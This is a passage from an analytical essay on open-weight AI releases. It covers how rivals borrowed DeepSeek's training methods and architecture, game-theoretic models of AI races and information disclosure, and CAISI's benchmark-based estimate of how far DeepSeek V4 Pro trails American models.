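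Mistral, a commercial rival, went further. *Magistral* (June 2025) describes an experiment in which the company trained its Mistral Medium 3 model on about 1.3 million solutions generated by R1, then applied reinforcement learning to the hardest problems. The resulting model matched R1 on mathematics and coding tests five months after DeepSeek released R1. Mistral got the R1 outputs it needed from data sets that other people had already made and shared. A closed model's outputs would have worked too, as the dispute over distillation of American models shows, but the developer of a closed model can forbid distillation and cut off users it catches doing it.

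Other teams took only DeepSeek's method and applied it to other models. Zhang and colleagues list fifteen reinforcement learning projects besides DeepSeek's own, and ten of them started from Alibaba's Qwen models. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, used its own base model. These teams learned the method from DeepSeek's written report, but most of them could apply it only because Alibaba had released open weights.

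Open-R1, a project by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, used both DeepSeek's report on R1 and the released copy of the model. It set out to rebuild the whole process, from distillation to the final stages of training, and shared its code and data, according to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025). Anyone trying to reproduce R1 after that could start with details that DeepSeek had left out.

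### The spread of GRPO

The training algorithm behind R1, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), spread through a paper. DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 in a paper about an earlier model, DeepSeekMath. The established algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually trains a second model, called a critic, to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. GRPO does without the critic. It has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer with the rest of the group:

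*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ) / σ

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

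By March 2026 GRPO was widely used to train reasoning models, as *SmartThinker* (2026) reports. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two versions altered by other researchers. Dr. GRPO drops the division by σ because that step introduces a bias, and DAPO, from ByteDance, loosens the limit on how far one round of training may change the model.

R1's weights contributed little to this spread, since anyone could have read about the GRPO algorithm before R1 existed. R1 did provide strong evidence that GRPO worked on a very large model. But the algorithm doesn't seem to have been essential, because three of the fifteen projects in the survey by Zhang and colleagues used ordinary PPO. They shared with DeepSeek the simpler idea of rewarding a model for answers that a computer can check.

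### Models built on V3's design

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many small networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each word or part of a word, so a very large model needs much less computation to run. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) explains that V3 also uses multi-head latent attention, a technique DeepSeek introduced to compress the information a model stores about earlier text.

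Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published Kimi K2 seven months later. The Kimi Team's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes the design as similar to V3's. K2 has the same 61 layers and the same form of attention, but 1.04 trillion parameters instead of 671 billion and 384 experts per layer instead of 256. Moonshot AI's web page for the release, *Kimi K2*, presents K2 as a scaled-up version of Moonlight, an earlier, smaller Moonshot model that also resembles V3.

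Moonshot tested DeepSeek's choices before adopting them. V3 has 128 attention heads, parts of the network that each track different relations in the text. Moonshot found that doubling the number of heads reduced prediction error by only about 0.5% to 1.2%, while going from 64 to 128 increased the computation needed to process a very long text by 83%, so it used 64. Moonshot's preferred training method also sometimes became unstable, and a common remedy did not work with the latent attention it had copied from DeepSeek. Its researchers had to invent another, which they published for DeepSeek and everyone else to use.

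Mistral's Large 3, from December 2025, is closer still to V3. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* finds that the two models have the same architecture, except that Large 3 has half as many experts, each twice as large, and an added component for reading images. The software company Red Hat also calls the design "DeepSeekV3-style" in *About Mistral 3 large language models*. Mistral released no technical report, and the text of its announcement, *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), does not mention DeepSeek. Raschka could see the resemblance because Mistral had published the model, so a release can reveal a design that the developer has not described.

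Neither company seems to have built on V3's weights. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that models process, and Mistral says it trained Large 3 from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia processors. Raschka thinks Mistral's claim is probably true, because the company uses its own system for dividing text into tokens. DeepSeek had saved both companies much of the design work, but they still had to pay for training.

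Other developers have continued to borrow DeepSeek's techniques. In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka counts 138 entries in a gallery of models, of which 36 use latent attention or something close to it, including 30 from developers other than DeepSeek. Twelve of those 30, including Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, also use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a later technique that lets a model consult only the most relevant parts of a long text. The gallery is one expert's selection and counts successive versions of a model separately, so these figures show that the techniques are popular but don't measure their share of the field. Amazon's Ergo, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra all use a different kind of attention.

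Chinese developers also use techniques found in American open models. Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, compresses its experts in essentially the same way as Nemotron 3 Ultra. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on the release, reports that Moonshot in turn gave others a 47-page technical report and six software packages along with the weights. The packages include the system in which the model practised tasks during reinforcement learning.

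### How much the copying matters

Defenders of open release can answer that most of these ideas would have spread without any weights. GRPO came from a paper, and V3's design is in its technical report. Bostrom noted in 2017 that researchers at the big companies regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and that staff and interns took ideas with them when they changed employers. This is a good defence of publishing weights, but not of publishing the report, and it doesn't address the teams that trained their models on R1's solutions. A developer that wants only to let rivals measure its model could publish the weights and say little about the training, as Mistral did with Large 3. Rivals could still test the model, see its structure and train on its outputs, but they would learn much less about how to make another.

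Another answer is that imitation helps followers catch up without making the leaders any faster. Bostrom largely agrees, since he expects slightly more openness to have only a modest effect on the overall speed of AI development. Some economists would expect an even smaller effect, because a company that cannot keep its discoveries secret has less reason to pay for research. Copying also takes time and effort, so whoever had the idea keeps a temporary advantage. Seven months passed between the releases of V3 and K2, and nearly a year between those of V3 and Mistral Large 3.

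But this answer does not address Bostrom's main objection. He worries more about the leader's advantage shrinking than about the frontier advancing faster, and a follower that catches up shrinks that advantage even if the frontier advances no faster. Imitators can also overtake the developers they copy, as Moonshot did when it borrowed DeepSeek's design in 2025 and had the strongest open-weight model by the end of 2026. How much this copying has tightened the race with the closed American laboratories is less clear, because nobody knows how far behind Moonshot would be if it had designed everything itself. The closed laboratories could also be using DeepSeek's techniques, but they disclose too little about their models for outsiders to tell.

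Followers can also copy safety methods, and Bostrom favours sharing those without hesitation. Outside researchers may also notice dangers that a developer has talked itself into ignoring. But Bostrom doubts that broader openness would do much for safety, because developers would probably share safety work anyway, so the extra openness would speed up other research more. Laboratories that build on the same code may also inherit the same flaw. In the survey of R1's imitators, the fifteen reinforcement learning projects rewarded accuracy, format or brevity, and none is listed as rewarding safety. These were mostly experiments in mathematics and coding, so the omission is unsurprising, but it shows that imitators can copy only the part that improves performance.

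Bostrom gives another reason why sharing could ease a race. Developers who expect to benefit from advanced AI even if someone else builds it first have less reason to put speed before safety, and should find it easier to cooperate. This only works if they believe the sharing will continue when the stakes are highest. They have little reason to believe that when a developer can close its next model whenever it likes, leaving rivals with only the weights they have already downloaded.

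## What race models and experiments say about knowing a rival's capability

The two cases differ on what a developer does once it can see how close a rival is. Game theorists have studied that question since at least 2013, mostly by modeling competitors who know more or less about each other and calculating how much safety they would give up to win.

### Two teams and one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that much of the later work extends. In it, several teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

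A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe win is worth 1 to the winner. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much the team loses from the rival's win. Teams with an enmity of 0 don't care who builds the AI, while at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The upper limit μ sets how much capability matters. If μ is small, a team can make up for almost any difference in capability by dropping its precautions.

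Armstrong and his two colleagues compare three situations. Under public information, every team knows every team's capability. Under private information, each team knows only its own. With no information, teams do not even know their own. The researchers thought the last situation was close to the state of AI research at the time, when organisations knew what money and staff they had but not how hard the problem was.

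Under public information, the leader's safety depends only on enmity and on its lead over the second team, written Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. To match its score, the second team has to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*) on average. It will not bother to compete as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

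The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e*, capped at 1, and still win. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, that limit is 0.6. If the leader chose 0.8, the second team could match it with a safety of 0.5, which is better than the 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 it would get by losing. If the lead is zero, the leader has to give up safety entirely.

With no information, two identical teams choose the same safety level. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the half of races that the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(2*e*), with *s* again capped at 1.

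Under private information, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), up to the same maximum. Strong teams expect to win and can therefore be careful, so most of the danger comes from weak teams. The table gives the overall chance of disaster for two teams in two versions of the race.

| Race | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, skill matters (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
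| Lower enmity, skill matters little (*e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Most of these figures are easy to check. On average, the better of two random teams has two thirds of the maximum capability and leads the other by one third of it. In the second race, the winner's average capability is therefore 0.33 and its average lead is 0.17. Dividing 0.33 by 1.5 gives a safety of 22% under private information, and dividing 0.17 by 0.5 gives 33% under public information. In the first race, leads above 1 add no safety, so the average safety under public information falls to 58%.

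Ignorance is safest in both races, but whether private or public information is safer depends on how much skill matters (μ). With private information, a disaster usually requires a weak winner, which means both teams must be weak. With public information, it requires only that the teams be close in skill. As μ rises, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close, so private information becomes safer than public. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share what they know about their capabilities when enmity and μ are both low, and keep it private when either is high.

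An open-weight release moves a race from private information towards public information. Neither release nor secrecy can restore the safer state in which no developer knows anyone's capability, because developers test their own models. The relevant comparison for open release is therefore between the last two columns, and in this model either can be safer.

Adding teams also raises the risk in the first race. With public information, the risk of disaster is 42% for two teams and 67% for five, because the best two of five are usually closer together than two teams alone. A release that enables more developers to compete near the frontier can therefore add danger even if nobody learns anything new about the existing competitors.

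### Races that the weaker side can win

In Armstrong's model, the rival with the better score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager thought this assumption too strong for research, where luck plays a part. In a summary of their paper, they give the example of graphite, which Enrico Fermi was the first to use to slow neutrons in a reactor. Soviet scientists, who were behind, had already discovered that graphite could do this but had not applied it.

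Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the rest of the model for two states but replace the certain win with a logistic contest. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, state 1 wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The number *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When *m* is 0, each side has an equal chance of winning. A lead of 0.5 in score gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 95% chance when *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

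Decisiveness matters most to rivals who know they are level. If one of them cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. The cut again lowers its expected payoff by ε/2 through the added risk of disaster, so the gain and loss balance at *s* = 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, level rivals take no risk if *m* is below about 2.2. Their safety is 0.37 when *m* is 6 and 0.11 when *m* is 20, whereas in Armstrong's model it is 0. Knowing that a rival is close is therefore dangerous only if a small advantage is likely to settle the race.

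In this model, some pairs of states learn from disclosure that they are far apart in capability and compete less, while others learn that they are close and cut safety to win. The first effect is larger when decisiveness is low, which makes public information safer than private information. The reverse is true when decisiveness is high. In the simulation that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private information becomes safer at about *m* = 6.

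At these values the average gap between two states is 0.48. If both are equally careful and *m* is 6, a state with that lead wins about 95% of the time. Public information is therefore the riskier kind only in races where an ordinary lead nearly guarantees victory. Even then its disadvantage cannot keep growing, because Armstrong's formulas, which describe the limit of extreme decisiveness, give a risk of about 49.5% here with either kind of information. The switch at 6 is only an illustration, since a different μ or enmity would change the results.

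Nobody can measure decisiveness directly, but Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when researchers know what to do and can predict how long it will take. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would have enough material. Their spending on the project reached 0.4% of national income by 1944, and they continued despite the fear that a test might ignite the atmosphere. This history fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would by itself explain much of the new urgency.

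Some states do not race when they know they are far behind. Argentina and Brazil had most of the technical means to build nuclear weapons but gave up the attempt. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the large and well-known gap with the nuclear powers made a race futile. Supporters of open release hope it will have the same calming effect, but the two countries also stood to gain peaceful nuclear technology and avoid international retaliation.

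### When a release also narrows the lead

These models vary what competitors know but hold their capabilities fixed. An open-weight release may change both, since rivals can study the model and build on it. The change in capability is easy to add to Armstrong's model, because the leader's safety under public information is its lead divided by the level of enmity (Δ/*e*). If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. If the second team then copies enough to halve the gap to 0.3, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%, even though both teams knew their relative positions exactly before and after the copying.

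The same step changes the results for the two races in the first table. The last column assumes that imitation halves every lead.

| Race | Private | Public, same leads | Public, leads halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 33% | 42% | 67% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 78% | 67% | 83% |

In the first race, imitation does about three times as much harm as information. The second race is more awkward for supporters of open release, because information helps there but imitation can outweigh it. Knowing each other's capability lowers the risk by 11 percentage points, but halving the leads raises it by 17. Imitation cancels the benefit of disclosure once it has removed a third of the average lead.

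Luck changes this too. The next table shows results from the logistic contest for the same two leads, again with an enmity of 1 and public information.

| Decisiveness *m* | Risk with a lead of 0.6 | Risk with a lead of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 6% |
| 6 | 46% | 61% |
| 20 | 50% | 76% |
| No luck (Armstrong's model) | 40% | 70% |

When *m* is 2, the leader never cuts its safety, so all the danger comes from the trailing state. That state takes fewer risks as it catches up, so a narrower lead makes the race slightly safer. The fear that imitation makes a race more dangerous therefore depends, like the fear of disclosure, on small leads mattering a lot.

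*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that might deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. It finds that if the states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state will not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Helping it catch up could then remove its reason for caution. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version, a larger gap lowers risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones, so a narrower lead might even reduce risk where hostility is strongest.

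It also matters who publishes, because a leader that only downloads a weaker model shares nothing with its rivals. The halved leads apply when a leader publishes its own best work, or when followers use one another's releases to narrow the gap with a leader that publishes nothing.

In Armstrong's model, removing a lead altogether is more dangerous than narrowing it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches the opposite result for one kind of openness. In Gan's model, three laboratories race through the period in which AI takes over AI research, from systems that can automate machine-learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Racing laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on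 computing power for research, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Those figures are judgments, so only the comparison is a result of the model.

Gan then supposes that every laboratory publishes each discovery at once. They all slow to the pace of the common rule, because no laboratory can get ahead by going faster, and because each laboratory's research now moves everyone's models forward, so each bears all the danger that its own research adds. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, a tie is very dangerous because either of two level teams can still pull ahead by cutting safety.

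Gan notes that real releases fall short of this ideal because they come late, leave out some research and also reach foreign rivals. A developer that publishes a months-old model and keeps its newest work private narrows the gaps between competitors but still leaves a prize for winning the race. Together, the two models suggest that a little openness could be more dangerous than either secrecy or complete openness, although neither is a direct test of this.

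### Watching a rival over time

Armstrong's teams and the two states each make one choice and then learn who has won. Real competitors make many choices and can respond to each other, so a firm may agree to slow down if it can check that its rival has slowed down too.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Progress by the more advanced firm adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, there is no further risk, and they keep earning from what they have built. At first the profits are worth the danger, but later each firm would like to stop if the other does.

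If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past a certain level of technology in any equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither firm would want to change alone). A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will see it and stop too. If each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a delay, the firm that stops first loses business to a rival that is still advancing and remains exposed to the danger that the rival creates. With a long enough delay, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium, though there are still other equilibria in which both firms stop in time.

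In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, racing leads to disaster after one period on average, yet racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 periods on average to notice that its rival has stopped. Distrust does far more damage than this delay, because every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm thinks it very likely that the other will never stop, whatever happens.

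Better monitoring can make matters worse before it helps. Suppose each firm sees only about an 8% chance that the other would ever stop. If news that a firm has stopped travels slowly, there is an equilibrium in which two willing firms both stop immediately, because waiting to check would take too long. When the average delay falls below about 2.3 periods, each prefers to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6 periods. In this example, the problem appears only when trust is extremely low.

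In this race model, firms observe whether a rival has stopped. An open-weight release is poor evidence of that. It proves that the developer was still working when it trained the released model, but a long time without a release could mean that the developer has stopped, failed or decided to keep its next model closed.

A second model fits open release better because it concerns hidden capability. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that can choose any speed from a complete pause to a full race, and change it at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the best AI gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms may keep to a safe pace because each knows that the other would respond to cheating. If capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its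 rival notices, and the temptation to cheat grows with the length of that delay.

This result is the strongest theoretical support for the view that seeing a rival's capability reduces racing. It differs from Armstrong's because the firms have time to react. In a single final sprint, a firm can use information about a close rival only to decide how much safety to give up, whereas in a long contest it can also use that information to reward restraint. But the result supports prompt disclosure, and a developer that finishes a model in March and publishes it in September creates the kind of delay that Fudenberg and Koh warn about.

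### Certainty that superintelligence is possible

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two states would rather pause than race to superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all economically useful work. In its model, a state that pauses is perfectly safe, while one that races is faster but has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI if it wins, a figure the paper bases on surveys of researchers. In Armstrong's model, a disaster is worth 0, the same as a rival's victory when enmity is at its highest. In this paper's model, a disaster brings a loss, *C*, that can be several times the value of winning, which is set at 1.

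The outcome is one of four "worlds". If *C* is high enough, both states pause whatever the other does. If it is low enough, both race. In between is a world of trust, in which each state will pause if it expects the other to, as in the Stag Hunt. In the fourth world, the leader pauses and the state behind races in the hope of overtaking it.

Roussel and colleagues find that certainty about superintelligence encourages racing. In their model, σ stands for uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. For two equally capable states that gain nothing if the other wins, a mutual pause can hold once the cost *C* reaches about 1.6 if σ is 0.1, or about 0.8 if σ is 0.2. But σ plays the same role in the formula as luck does in the logistic contest, so 1/σ is equivalent to decisiveness. The result therefore repeats, for a choice between racing and pausing, what Emery-Xu and colleagues found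 about decisive races. It is weak evidence of what governments would do if they became convinced that superintelligence was coming, because the model doesn't represent that belief separately.

The model does apply to narrower leads. With σ at 0.1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader pauses whatever the cost of disaster, *C*, but the state behind races unless *C* is at least 3.9. If the two states are level, a mutual pause can hold if *C* is at least 1.6. Catching up can thus make possible an agreement that the weaker state would otherwise have refused. But it can also lead both states to race, which they certainly will if *C* is below 1.6 and may still do out of distrust until *C* reaches about 8.9.

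All the states in this model know how far apart they are. Roussel and colleagues conjecture, based on Armstrong's result, that uncertainty about the gap would make a pause easier to sustain, but they do not calculate the effect. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their affiliation does not affect the thresholds, which follow from the stated assumptions, but it is a reason to look closely at the paper's further claim that a moratorium is becoming more realistic.

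### A race played by volunteers

Models assume that competitors calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved. They recruited 471 participants online and put them in pairs, with each player acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and tied players split it.

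Choosing Unsafe more often also raised a player's own risk of a setback. A player who won or tied could then lose everything earned in the task, with a maximum probability of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the results supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than players facing 60%, and people who were more willing to gamble in a separate test were not more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Simple averages suggest that this group behaved somewhat differently from the other two, but the paper's tables and a figure caption give opposite directions for the difference.

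The main findings come from a later search through 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round (coefficients of 0.61 to 0.86, depending on what else the regression includes). Players who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

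The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe (coefficient −0.296). This result is barely significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.048), and only when the regression includes every interaction and the player's opening move. Without the opening move, *p* is 0.113. Even the tendency to copy opponents is weaker in the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance (coefficient 0.28, *p* = 0.057).

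The experiment cannot settle whether seeing a rival calms or alarms people, because it had no comparison group that could not see the opponent. After each round, all players learned their opponent's choice, earnings, risk and progress. The results hint that people respond more to how a rival behaves than to how far ahead it is. If this holds for developers, an open-weight release shows them the less important of the two, since rivals can judge what a model can do from the weights much better than they can judge which precautions its developer skipped.

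### Which assumptions fit today's firms and states

The assumption of a single prize fits firms badly. Moonshot AI trails the best closed models and still has customers, and no large American laboratory has gone out of business because it lost the lead, so enmity is usually well below 1 for a firm. The market lead also changes hands often, which suggests low or moderate decisiveness. Under those conditions, letting competitors see each other's capabilities is beneficial in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, and a narrower lead does little harm.

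States may see the race differently. President Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". A government that believes this has high enmity, and it will regard the race as highly decisive if it also thinks the remaining steps are clear. Firms could come to see the race the same way if AI takes over most AI research, as in Gan's scenario, because a small lead might then grow quickly. Competitors in the models act on their beliefs, so a state that believes the race is decisive can take risks even if it is mistaken.

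All the models assume that working on safety slows developers down. This is partly true of AI developers, who can use computing power and staff time either for testing or for building a better model. But customers and regulators also demand some safety. In their summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the leading laboratories regularly published their results and still invested significantly in safety research, which Armstrong's model would not predict. They attribute this to the uncertainty of research, and advise readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

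Armstrong's model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. But several developers now run powerful AI at the same time, and any of them could have a serious accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues try a version in which the loser's precautions also matter. The race becomes more dangerous, because each state bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. An open release increases the number of organisations whose precautions matter, since anyone who runs or modifies the AI model needs to take them.

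Today's rivals can test each other's released models but not the ones a laboratory still keeps to itself, so information about capabilities is neither fully public nor fully private. This resembles the deployment delay in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, whose model also fits what some executives say they want. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, answered, "I think so," and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Such statements are not binding, but a willingness to pause if everyone else does fits a Stag Hunt rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma.

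Finally, in the race models, teams learn each other's capability from an outside source, whereas a real developer chooses whether and when to release an AI model. A developer that is close behind may publish to win customers, and one that wants to look weaker than it is may publish nothing or only an old model. Rivals who know this will wonder why a developer released a model. Emery-Xu and colleagues list voluntary disclosure among the questions their model leaves open.

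## How accurately a rival can be measured from its open model

A tester who downloads a rival's weights can only estimate its capabilities, while models of an AI race with public information assume exact knowledge. DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how rough the estimate can be. Its developer and several outsiders measured it, and their results put it anywhere from two to eight months behind the best American models.

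The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of the scores that DeepSeek published, which were about level with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. DeepSeek itself was more modest, writing in its technical report that V4 trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months", according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* quotes the same estimate, though its writers thought the gap felt larger. CAISI's estimate of eight months is therefore two to five months longer than DeepSeek's own, rather than the six months implied by the two-month figure.

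### From test scores to months

To combine nine tests into one figure, CAISI borrowed from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has a capability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))).

A statistical program then finds the model capabilities and task difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures of 35 models across 16 benchmarks. Because the program estimates how hard each task is, CAISI can compare models that were given different tests.

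CAISI reports the results on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's lag by finding an earlier American model at the same level, which was GPT-5, from August 2025.

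The statistical error in V4's score is small. CAISI gives a 95% margin of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also stood near 800, the best American score rose by about 460 points in the eight months before GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, 28 points is about two weeks of progress. But the margin doesn't cover errors from choosing the wrong tests or running them the wrong way, and most of the disagreement about V4 is over which tests to use and how to run them.

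### Public tests and held-out tests

A held-out benchmark keeps its questions private so that developers cannot have trained on them. Two of CAISI's nine tests are held out, although ARC-AGI-2's organisers warn that a few outsiders may have seen its questions. The table gives the percentage scores on seven of the nine tests. It omits two mathematics tests on which all four models scored at least 92%.

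| Test | Subject | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (held out) | Software | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
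| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |

The gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 was very different on the two software tests. V4 came within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test in which a model repairs reported faults in well-known programs. It trailed by 34 points on PortBench, a test CAISI built and keeps private, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

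DeepSeek may have tuned V4 to the public test or let some of the questions slip into its training data, but that cannot explain all of the difference, because V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose tasks are public. OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.4 mini, dropped from 73% to 41%, almost exactly as V4 did. OpenAI may have tuned its model to public tests too, but a simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and better separates strong models from middling ones. The table alone cannot show how much of the difference is due to tuning or leaked questions.

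CAISI had seen a similar pattern in late 2025, when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored within a point of GPT-5 on a broad test of knowledge and slightly higher on one mathematics test, but it solved 40% of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, against GPT-5's 73.5%. All three tests were public. Chinese open models seem to come closest to American ones on short questions with definite answers and to fall further behind on long, multi-step tasks.

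*How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the group that runs the WeirdML machine-learning test, gives better evidence about the effect of test secrecy. It covers 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each one, the analysts set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model to pass each threshold and the first open one. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The first range is close to DeepSeek's estimate for V4, and the second is close to CAISI's.

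The analysts think that developers of open models are training to the public tests, deliberately or not. They also describe two ways in which private tests can exaggerate the lag. First, researchers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the Chinese developer's own service and use another company's copy of the model, and unnoticed faults in that copy can lower the score. Second, private questions can reach the developers of closed models, which could give those models an advantage over one that the tester runs on their own hardware. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and anyone who tests a closed model on ARC has to send the questions to an outside server.

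### Criticism of CAISI's tests

Brand and Lambert (2026) published the most detailed criticism of the V4 result two weeks later, in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*. They argue that V4's low overall score comes from just three tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI says in a note to its table that it ran only part of CTF-Archive on V4 and used its statistical model to fill in the rest. Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench. CAISI calculated ARC-AGI-2 scores differently from the public leaderboard.

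CAISI gave each of the five subjects equal weight, which makes these tests more important because V4 took only one test in cybersecurity and one in abstract reasoning. If the weights apply to the nine tests V4 took, those two count for a fifth of the total each and PortBench for a tenth, so the three disputed tests make up half. The three mathematics tests, on which V4 nearly matched the best models, together count for a fifth.

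CAISI committed to its full set of tests before running its evaluation, which is a good defence against the suspicion that it picked tests to make a Chinese model look bad. This doesn't show that the tests are a fair sample of what AI models do, and a different set chosen just as honestly could have given a different result.

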